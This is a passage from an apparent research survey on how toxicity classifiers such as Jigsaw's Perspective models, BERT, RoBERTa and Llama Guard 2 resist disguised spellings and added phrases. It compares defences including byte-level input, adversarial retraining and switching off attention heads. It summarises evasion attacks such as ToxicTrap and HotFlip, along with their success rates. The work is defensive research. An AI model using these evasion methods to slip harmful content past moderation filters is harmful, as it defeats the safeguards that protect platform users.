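Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2019), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, built a model of the first kind, the Contextual Denoising Autoencoder (CDAE). An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its input. A denoising autoencoder receives a damaged version and learns to produce the undamaged one. The CDAE works as follows:

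1. A convolutional network slides over the letters of each word and turns them into one list of numbers. Any spelling gets a list, so there is no unknown token.
2. A transformer with six layers adjusts each list according to the surrounding words.
3. During training, a program perturbs 70% of the words and hides 10%, and the model has to predict the original words. The training text came from web pages and Jigsaw's public comments.
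4. For classification, the team discarded the predicted words and averaged the numbers from the last four layers. They joined these to fastText embeddings and passed the result to a recurrent network that produces the toxicity score.

The CDAE's numbers can reflect more than one possible word, whereas a spelling corrector has to choose one. This helps with a word such as "duck", which can be a bird or a disguised swear word, because the classifier can weigh both possibilities against the rest of the comment.

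Kurita and colleagues designed an attack that needs no access to the classifier. They trained a logistic regression on 1.8 million public comments and listed the 50,000 words it associated most strongly with toxicity. A program then altered every listed word in the test comments by shuffling its inner letters, swapping in look-alike characters or replacing it with a similarly spelled dictionary word. In a separate attack, the program copied harmless phrases from a comment and added them to the comment's end.

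Ten people rated altered or unaltered versions of 200 comments, half of them toxic. The unaltered version got the higher toxicity rating 14% of the time, and the difference between versions was not statistically significant. With two ratings per version, the test could have missed a moderate loss of toxicity.

The table gives recall on Wikipedia comments for models trained only on clean ones.

| Model | Clean | Altered letters | Added phrases | Both |
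|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on words | 0.82 | – | – | 0.34 |
| fastText | 0.90 | – | – | 0.49 |
| ELMo | 0.89 | – | – | 0.57 |
| BERT | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.60 |
| CDAE | 0.89 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.60 |

The CDAE caught slightly more comments than BERT when the attack altered letters and fewer when it added phrases. The two tied when the attacks were combined. On altered letters, the CDAE had the advantage of being trained on the same three kinds of alteration that the test used, while BERT was trained on none of them. Kurita and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires knowing the kinds of edit in advance, though not which words the attacker will target.

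ELMo, an older language model, also builds its embeddings from letters with a convolutional network, but its training did not include damaged words. It lost 36% of its recall under the combined attack, compared with 34% for BERT and 33% for the CDAE, so reading letters gave it no advantage over BERT's subwords. Kurita and colleagues conclude that character networks need explicit training on misspellings to resist them.

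Averaging the probabilities from BERT and the CDAE raised recall under the combined attack to 0.73, but it also produced more false positives, so F1 stayed at 0.59. The published scores imply that precision fell from about 0.59 for BERT alone to 0.50. When both models had also trained on perturbed comments, the combination reached a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.63, ahead of BERT (0.77 and 0.61) and the CDAE (0.73 and 0.60).

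### Jigsaw's byte-level model

Jigsaw's model, which Lees and colleagues call Unified Toxic Content Classification (UTC), merges bytes. Its input stage comes from Charformer, a design that learns how to group bytes while it learns the task, whereas a subword tokenizer fixes its vocabulary before the model starts training.

The model processes a comment in these steps:

1. It looks up an embedding for each byte. A convolution five bytes wide then blends each embedding with its neighbors.
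2. It cuts the sequence into blocks of one byte, then separately into blocks of two, three and four. It pools the embeddings in each block into one, X.
3. A learned linear function gives each block a score, p.
4. Each position i now belongs to four blocks, one of each size b. A softmax turns their scores into weights that add up to 1: P(b,i) = e^p(b,i) / Σₖ e^p(k,i), where k runs over the four sizes.
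5. The new embedding for the position is the weighted sum of its four blocks, Σ_b P(b,i) × X(b,i).
6. It averages neighboring positions in pairs, which halves the length, and passes the result to an ordinary transformer.

Suppose the text is just "idiiot". The table shows the blocks that contain its third letter, with invented scores, and the corresponding blocks in "idiot".

| Block size | In "idiot" | In "idiiot" | Score | Weight |
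|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | i | i | 0 | 8% |
| 2 | io | ii | 1 | 22% |
| 3 | idi | idi | 2 | 61% |
| 4 | idio | idii | 0 | 8% |

Most of the weight here falls on the block "idi", which both spellings share. The later blocks differ because blocks start at fixed positions, so an extra letter moves every letter after it relative to the block boundaries. As a result, "ot" in "idiot" lines up with "iot" in "idiiot". The convolution in step 1 reduces this effect by giving each byte some information about its neighbors.

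The softmax changes smoothly with the scores, so training can adjust the grouping along with the rest of the model. For example, an emoji usually takes four bytes, so the model can learn to treat it as one block when its bytes line up with the block boundaries.

Halving the sequence length cuts the transformer's comparisons to a quarter. *Charformer* (2021) suggests that this need not reduce accuracy. On a multilingual question-answering test, its model averaged 62.6, compared with 61.8 for a similarly sized model that processed every byte.

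### Pretraining and size

Lees and colleagues pretrained the model on equal parts of multilingual web text and a private collection of about 4.6 billion messages and comments, some of which Perspective had processed for its clients. They trained it to fill in missing stretches of text, which averaged 20 bytes and made up 15% of the total.

The model was trained on much less text than the size of the collection suggests. Training took one million steps, each with 128 sequences of at most 512 bytes. Half of this data came from comments, which is at most 33 billion bytes, or about seven per comment in the collection, so most of the comments can't have been used in full.

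During pretraining, an encoder reads the damaged text and a decoder writes out the missing parts. A classifier doesn't need to generate text, so the team replaced the decoder with a layer that returns scores. They then fine-tuned the model on 38 million labeled comments in 18 languages, most of them in English, and a few examples from other languages.

They built two sizes:

| | Smaller | Larger |
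|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 102 million | 268 million |
| Transformer layers | 24 | 28 |
| Numbers per embedding | 512 | 768 |
| Fine-tuning steps per second | 32.9 | 15.0 |

A plain byte-level model with 200 million parameters ran at 18.3 steps per second. Merging the bytes raised this to 26.5, and also removing the decoder raised it to 32.9, the speed of the smaller model. Jigsaw deployed the larger model, which was more accurate than the smaller one but no faster than the plain byte-level model.

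The larger model took a median of about 200 milliseconds to score a comment at 15 requests per second. In a load test on a single chip, the smaller model took 45 milliseconds at 1,000 requests per second. Jigsaw expected the larger model to speed up with heavier traffic, since its servers would spend less time waiting to fill a batch.

### Random replacements

Lees and colleagues tested how well models handle disguised words, using Civil Comments, a public set of English news comments. They listed substitutes for each letter, such as "4", "@" or "/\" for "a". Vowels could also be replaced by an asterisk or deleted. A program then altered each letter with a fixed probability, which ranged from 0 to 50% across tests. It altered harmless comments as well as toxic ones, so a model couldn't do well by flagging everything with odd spelling.

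If each character has a 30% chance of being altered, a five-letter insult has a 17% chance of staying intact, compared with 34% for any one of its trigrams and 70% for any one letter. At a 50% chance of alteration, these figures fall to 3%, 13% and 50%. Every model's performance should therefore decline, with the smallest decline in models that read the smallest units.

The smaller byte-level model, the subword model mT5-small, a multilingual BERT customized by Jigsaw, and the older Perspective model all had similar AUC-ROC on clean comments. All four got worse as more letters were changed, but the byte-level model scored highest at every nonzero level of perturbation. None had been trained on such edits.

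The team then fine-tuned two of the models on comments with 30% of the letters replaced. The byte-level model recovered to 0.860, which Lees and colleagues describe as full recovery. MT5-small reached 0.845, which was 0.021 below its score on clean comments. Some of the recovery may be unrelated to spelling. The original scores came from models that hadn't been fine-tuned on Civil Comments, so the extra training also taught them how that dataset's raters judged toxicity.

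Random replacement is a poor imitation of an attacker, and Lees and colleagues say they didn't intend it to be realistic. At a rate of 30%, it changes about 30 letters in a 100-letter comment, most of them in words that don't affect toxicity. An attacker needs far fewer changes. The surrogate in *White-to-Black* also read characters, yet a HotFlip search fooled it with an average of 4.5 changes per comment. Jigsaw didn't report a search attack on its own model.

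### Mixed languages and ordinary text

Most of the model's other tests used unaltered comments. To test the model on mixed languages, Lees and colleagues selected comments in which a language detector assigned at least a quarter of the text to each of two or more languages. One set of about 32,000 came from Perspective's traffic and another of about 1,700 from a public competition. The table gives AUC-ROC.

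| Test | Customized BERT | mT5-base | Byte-level, smaller | Byte-level, larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed languages, Perspective traffic | 0.811 | 0.873 | 0.876 | 0.902 |
| Mixed languages, competition | 0.924 | 0.939 | 0.919 | 0.945 |
| All traffic, average of 12 languages | 0.840 | 0.906 | 0.910 | 0.919 |
| All traffic, English only | 0.982 | 0.973 | 0.977 | 0.977 |
| Covert toxicity, English | – | 0.607 | 0.604 | 0.607 |

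On comments from its own traffic that mixed languages, Jigsaw's larger model ranked a toxic comment below a harmless one 9.8% of the time, compared with 12.7% for mT5-base, which is about the same size. The older Perspective model scored 0.716, but it required users to specify a single language for each comment and didn't support all the languages in the data. Nearly every comment in both sets was partly English, so they provide little evidence about mixtures without English, such as Urdu and Hindi.

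The advantage disappeared on some other tasks. The customized BERT was best on ordinary English. On covert toxicity, where the hostility is implied rather than carried by particular words, the larger byte-level model tied with mT5-base. In a test on hateful tweets without further training, mT5-base did better, with an average F1 of 0.58 against 0.55. The byte-level model did better on emoji, labeling 91% of HatemojiCheck correctly after training on the Hatemoji data, compared with 87% for mT5-base.

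These results don't isolate the effect of reading bytes, because the models differed in other ways. Jigsaw's model was pretrained on the private comment collection, while mT5 was pretrained only on web text. The customized BERT was also trained on the comments, but its design and training differed from those of Jigsaw's model. Lees and colleagues credit the model's structure for its resistance to altered letters, but pretraining on comments could account for part of it. Jigsaw ran the tests itself, and outsiders can't settle the question because the comments, the labeled traffic and the model are all private.

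### Did English get the new model?

On December 9, 2021, Jigsaw launched the larger model for Arabic, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese, Korean, Polish and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English written in Latin letters. Earlier candidate models for these languages had been too inaccurate, too biased or too slow.

Perspective kept its old models for the languages it already supported, including English. English users could get a score from the new model only by requesting a separate experimental score. Lees and colleagues planned to move the remaining languages to the new model over time. Their account is unclear about Russian, which a footnote lists among the languages not yet moved and an appendix lists among those already moved.

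Jigsaw doesn't seem to have announced when English moved to Charformer, and later descriptions conflict. Jigsaw's *Research* page says that Perspective uses Charformer but doesn't name the languages. *Digital Guardians* (2025), a test on German news comments, describes the current Perspective as Charformer-based, but its source is the 2022 paper, in which German was not among the languages that had moved. *Bubble reachers and uncivil discourse in polarized online public sphere* (2024) still describes a separate convolutional network for each language.

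Perspective's scores contain some indirect evidence of a new model. In *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored English text generated with a method for making language models less toxic that other researchers had published only a few months before. The text's average worst-case toxicity had dropped from 33.2% to 23.6%, and they found no announcement that explained the drop. Either a new model or retraining the old one could have caused a change that large.

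Perspective's 501-character limit, which Hartmann and colleagues describe, is another hint. The byte-level model's pretraining sequences were at most 512 bytes long, and an unaccented English letter takes one byte. A limit of 501 would leave 11 bytes for the short prefix that the model puts before each text, though this may be a coincidence.

English probably moved to byte-level input at some point, but this is unproven. Without a date for the change, nobody can attribute the 2022 retest scores to it.

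### Newer comparisons

Most recent comparisons of byte and subword models use tasks other than abuse detection. *Hierarchical Autoregressive Transformers* (2025) describes a language model that builds each word from its bytes and then processes whole words, much as the CDAE did with letters. On multiple-choice questions, it lost less accuracy than a subword model when a program shuffled, randomized or deleted 10% of the characters in each word. When the questions were in capitals, the subword model lost three times as much accuracy as the byte model.

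A more robust model can do worse on clean text. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling* (2026), a byte-level model with 7 billion parameters solved 26.2% of a set of programming problems, fewer than its subword counterpart. But it scored 18.7%, much higher than the subword model, on a stricter measure that takes the worst result over five altered versions of each problem. Most of this advantage came from changes to spaces and indentation. In the same study, training mostly on compressed text made byte-level models more efficient while keeping most of their robustness.

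Training can make up some of the difference for subword models, but perhaps not for every edit. *Distilling Token-Trained Models into Byte-Level Models* (2026) converted a subword version of Meta's Llama 3.2 to bytes, then trained both kinds of model on perturbed passages in which the model has to choose the right ending. On text with spaces between the letters, as in "i d i o t", the subword model was still at 47% after ten rounds of training, while a byte-level model rose from 49% to 56%. On the study's overall robustness score, however, the subword model and two byte-level models all finished between 68.7 and 69.9.

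Character noise is still a problem for subword abuse classifiers. In *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA*, inserted characters hurt RoBERTa's performance far more than abbreviations did. Abbreviations lowered its F1 by less than one point, even at a rate of 30%. Both models tested were based on RoBERTa, so the results don't show whether a byte-level classifier would have been affected less.

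Very large models may not need character or byte input. GPT-3.5 reads subwords, yet it caught nearly all of HateCheck's misspelled English hate speech. Byte-level input is more useful for the small, fast classifiers that platforms run on every comment. One such classifier, Jigsaw's smaller model with 102 million parameters, reads bytes and can still handle heavy traffic.

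## Training classifiers on perturbed text

A classifier that reads letters or bytes still has to learn that "1d10t" means "idiot". Developers can teach it by adding altered text to the training data. This data can also help models that read subwords, so a platform can try this defence without redesigning its classifier.

### Three ways to get the examples

Data augmentation adds randomly perturbed copies of the training texts, with their original labels. A program can make the copies in advance, without querying the classifier, but they have to contain the kinds of edit that attackers use. *Robust Encodings* (2020), a study of defences against typos, tested this method with four random copies of each text. Developers also create extra training texts with language models or by translating a text into another language and back. *ToxiGAN* (2026) notes that these methods tend to tidy up informal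 and ungrammatical writing, so they may not supply misspelled insults.

A developer can instead attack the classifier and train it on the edits that fooled it. Some researchers call only this adversarial training, while others use the term for augmentation too. In the version that Pruthi and colleagues describe, the developer attacks the updated classifier again, adds the new examples, and repeats the process until accuracy under attack stops improving. The goal is to find the parameters θ that achieve

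min_θ Σ max_{x′ ∈ A(x)} L(f_θ(x′), y)

where A(x) is the set of allowed edits to a training text x, y is the text's correct label, and L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's answer gets worse. The inner part (max) picks the most harmful edit to each text. The outer part (min) adjusts the classifier so that the total loss from these worst edits is as small as possible.

Developers can't try every edit in A(x), so they use an attack to approximate the inner maximization. With images they can follow the gradient, but *Robust Encodings* explains that the standard gradient method doesn't work on BERT, because a typo can change the number of tokens and a small change to one embedding can't turn one token into three. Some developers instead shift the embeddings of the existing tokens in the direction that raises the loss. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) points out that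 this adds no new texts to the training data.

The third method is to have people write texts that fool the classifier, retrain the classifier on those texts, and let them try again. People can invent disguises that no program includes, and they label each text themselves instead of copying the label from an original.

### Why some edits are harder to cover

As the 2018 retraining showed, a classifier can easily learn a fixed substitution such as "1d10t" because the altered spelling never varies. But a space can go in any of four places in a five-letter word. If a comment has eight such words and each is split once, there are 4^8, or 65,536, ways to write it. Four randomly split copies would cover at most 0.006% of them.

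The number of ways to perturb a whole comment exaggerates the difficulty of training, because a classifier can learn the variants of each word from different comments. There are four ways to split "idiot" in two, and eight five-letter words have only 32 such splits in total. Other edits can produce far more versions of a single word. If each of the four gaps in "idiot" can hold one of 32 punctuation marks or nothing, the word has 33^4 forms, or about 1.2 million, and repeating letters can produce an unlimited number. To handle these edits, the classifier has to learn a general rule, such as ignoring punctuation inside words.

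A defence can also fail on kinds of edit that its training didn't cover. In *BERT-Defense*, Keller, Mackensen and Eger (2021) tested the spelling-repair method of Pruthi and colleagues, which is trained on inserted, deleted and swapped letters. The method did poorly on a benchmark that included look-alike letters, respellings by sound and missing spaces.

### Retraining against a search attack

Bespalov and colleagues used their ToxicTrap attack to improve the three classifiers it had fooled. They trained each classifier on clean text, added altered texts that fooled it, and trained it again. They then ran a new attack on the retrained classifier, which is a much harder test than reusing the old examples. They also trained a version of the tweet classifier on examples from five other attacks, including adapted forms of TextBugger and DeepWordBug.

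| Classifier | Altered training texts | F1 on clean text | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, single verdict | None | 0.823 | 99% |
| DistilBERT, single verdict | From ToxicTrap | 0.823 | 60% |
| DistilBERT, several labels | None | 0.587 | 99% |
| DistilBERT, several labels | From ToxicTrap | 0.594 | 72% |
| BERT, tweets | None | 0.730 | 72% |
| BERT, tweets | From ToxicTrap | 0.738 | 11% |
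| BERT, tweets | From five other attacks | 0.685 | 6% |

Training on ToxicTrap's examples made every classifier harder to fool without lowering F1 on clean text. The toxicity score for the altered version of "The village idiot" rose from less than 0.001 to 0.87 after retraining.

The improvement was much smaller on Jigsaw's comments than on tweets. ToxicTrap still fooled the single-verdict model on 60% of the toxic comments it had caught, although the attack now took 104 queries per comment instead of 48 and changed 13% of the words instead of 7%. Bespalov and colleagues don't explain the difference between the datasets. Only about 5% of the Jigsaw comments were toxic, which may explain both this difference and the original one in vulnerability.

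The 6% in the last row is for ToxicTrap, which Bespalov and colleagues call an unseen attack because the classifier had trained on the five other attacks but not on ToxicTrap. But those five make nearly the same edits as ToxicTrap. One takes synonyms from the same list of 20 nearest neighbors, and another inserts, deletes, swaps and replaces letters in the same ways. Bespalov and colleagues acknowledge that shared patterns may explain the result. The defence worked against a different way of searching for edits, but they didn't test it on a different kind of edit, such as removing the spaces or adding friendly words. Jigsaw's retraining on replaced letters has a similar limitation. Le and colleagues collected spellings for the defence separately from the attacker's, and found that an attack with a wider choice of edits still succeeded at least two thirds of the time.

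An attack success rate also doesn't count false alarms, so a classifier that flagged every text would seem impossible to fool. The F1 scores on clean text show that none of the retrained classifiers did this, but the five-attack version's score fell by 0.045.

### People trying to fool the classifier

For *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 annotators to write texts that a hate speech classifier would get wrong. The first classifier was a RoBERTa model trained on about 469,000 texts from 11 public datasets. The annotators saw how the classifier labeled each text they entered and could adjust their next attempt. Each of the four rounds produced about 10,000 texts, and after each round the team retrained the model on the new texts and the earlier ones.

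In the second round, the annotators worked from a list of tricks. Three involved spelling: replacing characters, stretching words with repeated letters, and putting spaces between letters. Another was to express hate with positive words such as "love". From this round on, the annotators also wrote a second version of most texts, edited just enough to reverse the label. The tricks suggested for harmless texts didn't include misspellings, so these second versions were probably the main source of harmless sentences with altered spelling.

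| Round | Share of texts that fooled the current model |
|---|---|
| 1 | 54.7% |
| 2 | 34.3% |
| 3 | 27.8% |
| 4 | 27.7% |

The model's error rates on the annotators' texts may understate its improvement, because the annotators were gaining experience. The rates also combine misspellings with sarcasm, rhetorical questions and many other tricks, and Vidgen and colleagues give no separate error rate for altered spelling. Accuracy on HateCheck, which includes five spelling tests, rose from 60% for the first model to about 95% for the last. However, the annotators' tricks targeted many of the same weaknesses as HateCheck, and 21 of their texts matched its sentences apart from capitals and punctuation.

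The project also showed that a test can overstate how well a defence works. After the second round, the model did well on new texts by annotators whose other texts it had trained on, but much worse on texts by annotators it hadn't encountered, because it had partly learned the habits of particular writers. Vidgen and colleagues therefore took about half of each test set from annotators who had contributed nothing to the training data.

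Kirk and colleagues continued the process with three more rounds, in which every text contained an emoji. The starting model had been trained on the earlier four rounds but on few texts with emoji, and it misclassified more than 60% of the annotators' first attempts. Training on about 2,000 examples with emoji raised its F1 on such texts from 0.49 to 0.77. The next two rounds brought no further gain, and F1 on texts without emoji stayed at about 0.84. When a disguise is new to a model, a few thousand examples can fix much of the weakness, but more of them may add little.

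Overall accuracy on HatemojiCheck rose from 78% to 87% or 88%, but the retrained models still had trouble with harmless sentences with disguised words, such as "I hate d0gs". Kirk and colleagues suggest that people write these less often than disguised slurs.

Human rounds are expensive. Vidgen and colleagues paid annotators £16 an hour for work spread over four months, and experts had to train and supervise them. Kirk and colleagues add that annotators can run out of ideas and start writing unrealistic or easy texts.

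### Learning new disguises without forgetting old ones

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on new data, so a platform that saves time by training its classifier only on the newest perturbation may make it worse at detecting toxicity under older ones. *ContiGuard* (Kang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) measured this loss for toxicity detection. Its dataset, DynEscape, contains Jigsaw comments altered in nine ways, with 2,584 training texts and 1,294 test texts for each. Six of the nine alter the characters in a word by inserting, repeating, swapping, removing, replacing or masking them. The other three replace phrases with abbreviations or slang, add distracting words, or add a self-introduction by an invented expert.

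A BERT classifier trained on one kind of alteration did well on that kind but worse on nearly all the others, often no better than chance. Kang and colleagues then trained classifiers on the nine kinds one after another, in four different orders. The table gives the average accuracy across those orders.

| Training method | After one kind | After nine kinds |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds together | 84.1% | 85.9% |
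| One kind after another | 84.2% | 78.3% |
| Best of eight existing methods against forgetting | 83.9% | 81.0% |
| ContiGuard | 87.2% | 86.5% |

Simple sequential training finished 7.6 percentage points below training on all kinds of perturbation together. That gap is a better measure of forgetting than the fall from 84.2% to 78.3%, which could also reflect differences in difficulty between the kinds. Sequential training finished between 74.1% and 80.5% depending on the order of the kinds, compared with 85.7% to 87.6% for ContiGuard.

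ContiGuard limits forgetting by storing some examples of each earlier kind of perturbation and training the updated classifier to represent them much as the old one did. It also uses GPT-4o-mini to generate possible meanings of an altered text and identify the parts that suggest toxicity, then combines this output with the text. Finally, it reduces the influence of features that don't help separate toxic texts from harmless ones.

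The language model's hints contributed most to ContiGuard's accuracy. Removing them lowered the final accuracy to 82.0%, while removing the stored examples lowered it only to 84.7%. On its own, GPT-4o-mini was 69.5% accurate on the altered texts, compared with 85.8% on the originals. The ordinary BERT classifier trained on everything together had no such hints, so better memory doesn't fully explain ContiGuard's advantage over it.

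Kang and colleagues also tested ContiGuard on NoisyHate, whose altered words come from real posts. ContiGuard scored higher than GPT-4o-mini's 80%, even when it didn't use the language model during the test. In that mode it processed about 220 texts per second. Training on only 20% to 60% of DynEscape gave better results on NoisyHate than training on the full dataset, perhaps because DynEscape's alterations are more extreme than the ones people make.

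The experiment measures how well a classifier learns a new type of perturbation from labeled examples. It provides less information about how the classifier performs before those examples are available. Retraining with 20% of the data, or about 500 texts per perturbation type, took around nine minutes. A platform would probably need much longer to notice a new type and label that many texts.

### Switching off attention heads

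Furniturewala and Zubiaga looked for a way to repair classifiers without retraining them. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which calculate how much each token should draw on the others. The BERT and RoBERTa models they studied have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024. The researchers switched off one head at a time by replacing its output with zeros, then measured accuracy on texts on which their gradient attack had succeeded.

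| Classifier and data | Accuracy recovered by switching off one head |
|---|---|
| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 70.4 points |
| BERT, Jigsaw | 50.5 points |
| Llama Guard 2, ToxiGen | 37.3 points |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 23.6 points |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 23.5 points |

The abstract reports a drop in accuracy of no more than 0.6 percentage points on clean text. That figure applies only to Jigsaw comments in their natural mix, about 8% of which are toxic. On a set that was half toxic, switching off RoBERTa's most important head lowered accuracy by 11.6 points. Furniturewala and Zubiaga didn't measure the loss for Llama Guard 2.

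They conclude that the heads in the Jigsaw models specialize in detecting toxic comments. To check this, they switched off two heads and varied the share of toxic comments in the test set. The table gives the results for RoBERTa on Jigsaw's data.

| Toxic share of the test set | Accuracy lost on clean text | Accuracy gained on attacked text |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.7 points | 87.1 points |
| 50% | 19.5 points | 48.6 points |
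| 90% | 36.9 points | 9.9 points |

Both columns change almost linearly. Extending the lines to an entirely toxic test set gives a loss of about 41 points on clean text and a gain of about zero on attacked text. BERT's figures also give a gain of about zero. Switching off the heads therefore seems to help the classifier recognize harmless comments that the attack had made look toxic, but almost none of the toxic comments that it had hidden. This offers little protection against evasion on Jigsaw's data. On ToxiGen, by the same calculation, it seems to recover about 40% of the hidden toxic statements for RoBERTa and 13% for BERT.

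Furniturewala and Zubiaga also compared the repair with two kinds of retraining. One shifts the embeddings during training, and the other, which they call data augmentation, adds one attacked text for every three clean ones. Each cell shows accuracy on clean text, then on attacked text.

| Defence | BERT, Jigsaw | RoBERTa, Jigsaw | BERT, ToxiGen | RoBERTa, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95%, 0% | 94%, 0% | 82%, 0% | 86%, 0% |
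| Two heads off | 95%, 66% | 94%, 73% | 81%, 29% | 86%, 30% |
| Shifted embeddings | 95%, 43% | 95%, 69% | 83%, 35% | 87%, 39% |
| Attacked texts added | 89%, 66% | 84%, 59% | 83%, 45% | 86%, 59% |

Adding perturbed texts to the training data worked best on ToxiGen and did not reduce performance on clean text. On Jigsaw, switching off attention heads appears to work best. Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the difference to the Jigsaw classifiers depending heavily on one head, while the ToxiGen classifiers spread the task over many.

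Part of the Jigsaw result may have a simpler explanation, which is that most of the comments were harmless. A program that called every comment harmless would score about 92% on the clean Jigsaw comments, at least 88% on BERT's attacked comments and at least 76% on RoBERTa's. Neither model reached those figures with two heads turned off.

The shifted embeddings gave unstable results on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's accuracy on attacked text fell from 69% after one pass through the training data to 12% after the second. The table shows the result from the best pass. All the defences were tested on examples built to fool the original models. A new attack on each repaired model, like the one Bespalov and colleagues ran, would probably succeed more often.

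Switching off heads helped more for some of the groups mentioned in the texts than for others. For BERT on Jigsaw, it recovered 67 points overall but only 50 for comments mentioning Black people and 58 for those mentioning white people. It recovered 90 or more for some groups, but each of those groups had fewer than 30 comments. On ToxiGen, the recovery ranged from 10 points for statements about Chinese people to 43 for those about Native Americans.

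Furniturewala and Zubiaga interpret these gaps as unequal vulnerability to attack, but the figures measure how well one repair works, not how often the attack succeeds against each group. On Jigsaw, the repair helps mainly with harmless comments, so a group whose attacked comments were more often toxic would show a smaller recovery for that reason alone. The ToxiGen figures are based on an average of just over 50 statements per group, and comparing the highest of 13 groups with the lowest exaggerates the differences.

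### False alarms and wrong labels

Training on altered insults can make a classifier score any unusual spelling as more toxic. If the invented word-level model from earlier sections trained on many toxic comments with misspelled insults, the weight of its unknown token might rise from 0 to 4. "You are an idiiot" would then score 0.73 instead of 0.05, but so would "Greetings from Llanelli" if "Llanelli" weren't in the model's vocabulary.

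Adding harmless comments with the same edits discourages a word-level model from treating unknown tokens as a sign of toxicity, because these tokens then appear in both classes. However, training would push the unknown token's weight back towards zero, and the model would miss "idiiot" again. A model that reads subwords, letters or bytes has a better chance of catching "idiiot" without flagging "Llanelli", because it can distinguish their spellings.

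A classifier trained on altered toxic comments alone may learn to flag harmless misspellings, so Kang and colleagues altered harmless comments too, as Gröndahl and colleagues had done in 2018. ToxicTrap edits only toxic texts, so the altered texts that Bespalov and colleagues added were presumably all toxic. They didn't report how often the retrained classifiers flagged harmless misspellings. Yang and colleagues found that training on ten split-character examples made GPT-4o-mini flag many more harmless sentences.

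Furniturewala and Zubiaga's Jigsaw results give a rough idea of how much training on attacked texts can harm performance on clean text, although their attack changed words rather than spelling. After this training, RoBERTa misclassified 16.4% of the clean comments. Only 7.9% of the comments were toxic, so even if RoBERTa missed all of them, it must also have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments.

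Wrong labels are another source of error. One of the five attacks that Bespalov and colleagues used for training turned an offensive tweet into "More curious lady Templars. That's my point." The original "offensive" label would be wrong for this text. The original labels would also be wrong for about one in nine of the raw texts that Zhu and colleagues collected from similar attacks.

Human rounds reduce this problem because other people check the labels. In the first round, a second annotator checked every text, and experts reviewed 1,011 of them. The team discarded 385. But checking doesn't always settle the label. Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect), fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, as the annotators wrote more texts that only implied hate.
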